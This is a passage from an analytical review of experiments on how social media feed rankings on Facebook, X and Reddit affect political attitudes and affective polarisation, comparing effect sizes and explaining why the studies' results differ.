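Facebook's emergency changes to the control group's feed after the election make these results harder to interpret. Bagchi and colleagues counted 63 of these "break-glass" changes, none of which Guess and colleagues reported. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day.

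A rough calculation suggests this can't explain the whole difference between the feeds. For every 100 posts from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Reversing a 24 percent drop would raise that to 78, still well below 100. The drop also began almost six weeks into the experiment, so a proper correction would probably be smaller. But the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted everything posted by users with two or more reports against them.

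The emergency changes could also have affected the results on attitudes. If Facebook's usual ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency version did so less, the experiment would have understated the benefit of leaving the ranked feed. Outsiders can't test this because Meta has not published the timing and exact effects of most of the changes. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major ranking changes, because a company that knows researchers are studying its feed could otherwise adjust the software to improve its image.

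### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiment took people off a ranked feed they were already using. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the seven-week experiment mentioned earlier for its findings on what X's algorithm promotes. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 participants to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed when they joined, so the researchers could test the switch in both directions. About 85 percent of participants later said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

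The next table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people started on the chronological feed) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people started on the ranked feed) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | No clear change |
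| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | No clear change |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | No clear change |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation, combined | No clear change | No clear change |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions followed a bell curve, a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who didn't about 53 percent of the time. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

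Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A lack of participants is an unlikely explanation, since that part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts that people follow. When people started using the ranked feed, it showed them posts from conservative political activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. Posts from these activists would still appear in their chronological feeds if they later left the ranked feed. To check this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed now had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't, though the two groups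 had not differed in this way at the start. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one mostly kept following the same accounts.

If this is right, a chronological feed does not undo the effects of ranking, because earlier recommendations have already influenced whom the person follows. This could also help explain the result on Facebook, where participants had used a ranked feed before the experiment began.

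But nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues had to infer persistence by comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't record, such as how much they like to be in control. Newly followed accounts probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 percent, so most of those who switched still followed none, and posts that the algorithm recommended directly probably contributed too.

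The rightward direction may be specific to X in 2023. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, although liberal posts were about twice as common in both. The share of posts from news organisations changed more, falling from 26.7 percent in the chronological feed to 11.3 percent in the ranked one. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the software promoted whatever drew engagement, which at that time was conservative content. On another platform or in another country, the same kind of ranking could push people to the left.

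### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied exposure to only one kind of post. They had an AI model check every political post in a user's For You feed on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to compromise and unwillingness to mix with the other side's voters. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. A complaint that the mayor's party had neglected a school's water pipes would not qualify. A post would probably qualify if it called everyone in the party evil, rejected any deal with it, approved of attacks on its officials and told readers to drop friends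 who voted for it.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024 with a total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

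People who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer than their control group did. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Both results are less likely to be flukes because the experiments had separate control groups and the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

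The two treatments had about equally large effects, which is harder to explain. Hostile posts made up about 10.6 percent of feeds before the changes, so the first treatment removed nearly ten posts in every hundred, while the second added only two or three. Posts that attack the other party from the reader's own point of view may be especially powerful, or the similarity may be a coincidence, because the estimates are imprecise.

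Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and people who saw more reported similar increases. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, but the change in feelings towards the other party remained. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted longer.

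Demoting the hostile posts was a friction in the strict sense used earlier, and people who scrolled far enough could still find them. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, adding that removal might raise concerns about censorship. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so the friction was hidden from most of them. The second treatment added no friction because it gave hostile posts more reach.

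A platform would also want to know whether calmer feeds drive people away. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X or in the rates of likes and reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports an effect on attitudes of two degrees in either direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

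The experiment is important largely because X was not involved. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments on platform features generally need the company's collaboration and rarely get it.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment mentioned earlier for its effects on time spent, used the same method on Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues chose three new ranking designs from a competition they held, added two of their own, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the five or to a control group. The treatments started in September and October 2024, so treated participants had used a changed feed for three to four months by the final survey in January 2025.

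| Ranking | What it did | Does it include friction? | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments to favour compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No, it only reorders | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage | Yes, demotion | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties | Yes, it takes some political posts out of the feed | No clear change |
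| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties to value | Yes, it takes political posts out of the feed | No clear change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | No, it only adds | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates showed less polarisation, though only two were statistically significant. Together, the treatments reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. Their trust in people in general also rose slightly. Stray and colleagues found no clear change in support for political violence, in empathy for the other side or in well-being.

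The results give some support for using friction. Favouring constructive posts had a clear effect only when the software also demoted toxic ones, but the difference between those two rankings was small enough to be due to chance. Add News worked just as well without demoting anything. The two rankings that removed political posts from the feed applied the strongest friction of the five but had no clear effect.

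The small decline in users' experiences, mentioned earlier, came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Friction may have had an advantage here, as Stray and colleagues found no significant decline among people whose software demoted toxic posts. It was the only one of the five rankings with a clear reduction in polarisation and no clear harm to users' experience. Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X, but the other four rankings appeared to contribute to the rise noted earlier, so a less divisive ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

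None of the rankings, including Add News, measurably improved people's knowledge of the news. This may be partly because the test asked people to judge whether five recent headlines were true or false, and the researchers chose them from the top stories, which many participants could have heard about elsewhere. Add News did, however, change how people felt about the parties. On Facebook in 2020, by contrast, a large percentage increase in posts from untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on attitudes.

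Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But people who stay in such a study for months may respond differently from those who leave. The sample also leaned Democratic, with 62 percent identifying as Democrats or leaning toward the party.

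### How large is 1.5 degrees?

For someone with a gap of 55 degrees, as in the earlier example, a reduction of 1.5 degrees would bring it to 53.5, a change that neither they nor anyone who knows them would notice. The effect on the whole index is so small that a random person from the treatment groups would be less polarised than one from the control group only about 51 percent of the time.

Some people may have moved more than the average, however. The average would also be 1.5 degrees if one person in ten moved by 15 degrees and the rest didn't move at all.

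Stray and colleagues compare the figure with the long rise in American polarisation. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the treatments reversed around two and a half years of growth. That comparison reflects how slowly the gap has grown as much as how much the rankings achieved. They also cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, which found an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Most of those attempts were one-off exercises, and the review expresses doubt that their effects would last or that anyone could deliver them to millions of people. A platform, by contrast, could apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

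The 2.11 degrees in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues measures only feelings towards the other party, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Some of that 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, so the challenge warmed them towards their opponents by less than 1.5 degrees.

The importance of a small change in feelings depends on what it leads to. Even a tiny shift across a whole country would be valuable if it made people less willing to excuse violence, but the experiment did not detect that effect.

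### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time with the new feed before the final survey | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Newest posts first | About 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on or off | About 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts demoted | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
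| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts added | 1 week | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new rankings | 3–4 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results seem to depend more on what the researchers changed than on how long the experiment lasted, since the shortest experiment had a clear effect and one of the longest had none. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen because they expected it to cause hostility. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes politics, news, entertainment and tone all at once. On X, for example, the algorithm added posts by political activists but also raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42 to 52 percent.

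The feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied also contained more hostility to remove. The study admitted only people whose feeds contained some politics, and political and social topics made up 32 percent of what they saw, compared with 13.5 percent on Facebook in 2020, though the definitions may not match. Demoting hostile posts would probably have less effect on a feed full of family photographs.

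Some of the experiments may have missed small effects. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on changed their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 standard deviations. Their published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 either way, so their experiment could have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It does rule out a large effect on affective polarisation over seven weeks.

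The results also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Feelings about the parties are hard to change in a few weeks, while opinions about a current event may be less fixed. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about affective polarisation, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. The Facebook experiment also measured other outcomes, but it only tested taking people off the algorithm, and doing that on X changed nothing either.

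The device people use can also weaken a treatment, because browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through its website. Stray and colleagues required people to do at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop computer, but didn't stop them from using their phones. Someone who did 40 percent of their reading on a desktop would have seen the ordinary feed for the other 60 percent. The effect would probably have been larger if the new rankings had covered phones.

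### What experiments on single users miss

The researchers in all of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook experiment, and Clementson argues that this limitation helps explain how small effects on individuals can coexist with serious risks for the platform as a whole.

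Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarised people like and share less polarising material, so a change in one person's feed could also improve their friends' feeds. This effect has little chance to build up in an experiment on individuals, because most of the participants' friends have ordinary feeds. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation by more than 1.5 degrees.

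That is plausible but not certain. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, some people who write them would become more civil, but others would look for wording that the classifier didn't recognise. Campaigns had no reason to try to evade a browser extension that few people used. Users who wanted the hostile posts could also move to another platform, which would lower average hostility on the first platform without making anyone less hostile.

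D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment with changing news lists did let some participants' clicks affect what later participants saw, but it measured which articles people chose, not how they felt about the other side. A fuller test would assign rankings to whole groups of people who follow one another, as in the community trial of prompts suggested earlier, and run long enough for members to change what they post. It would need many groups, because members influence one another, so a thousand people in one group provide much less evidence than a thousand strangers.
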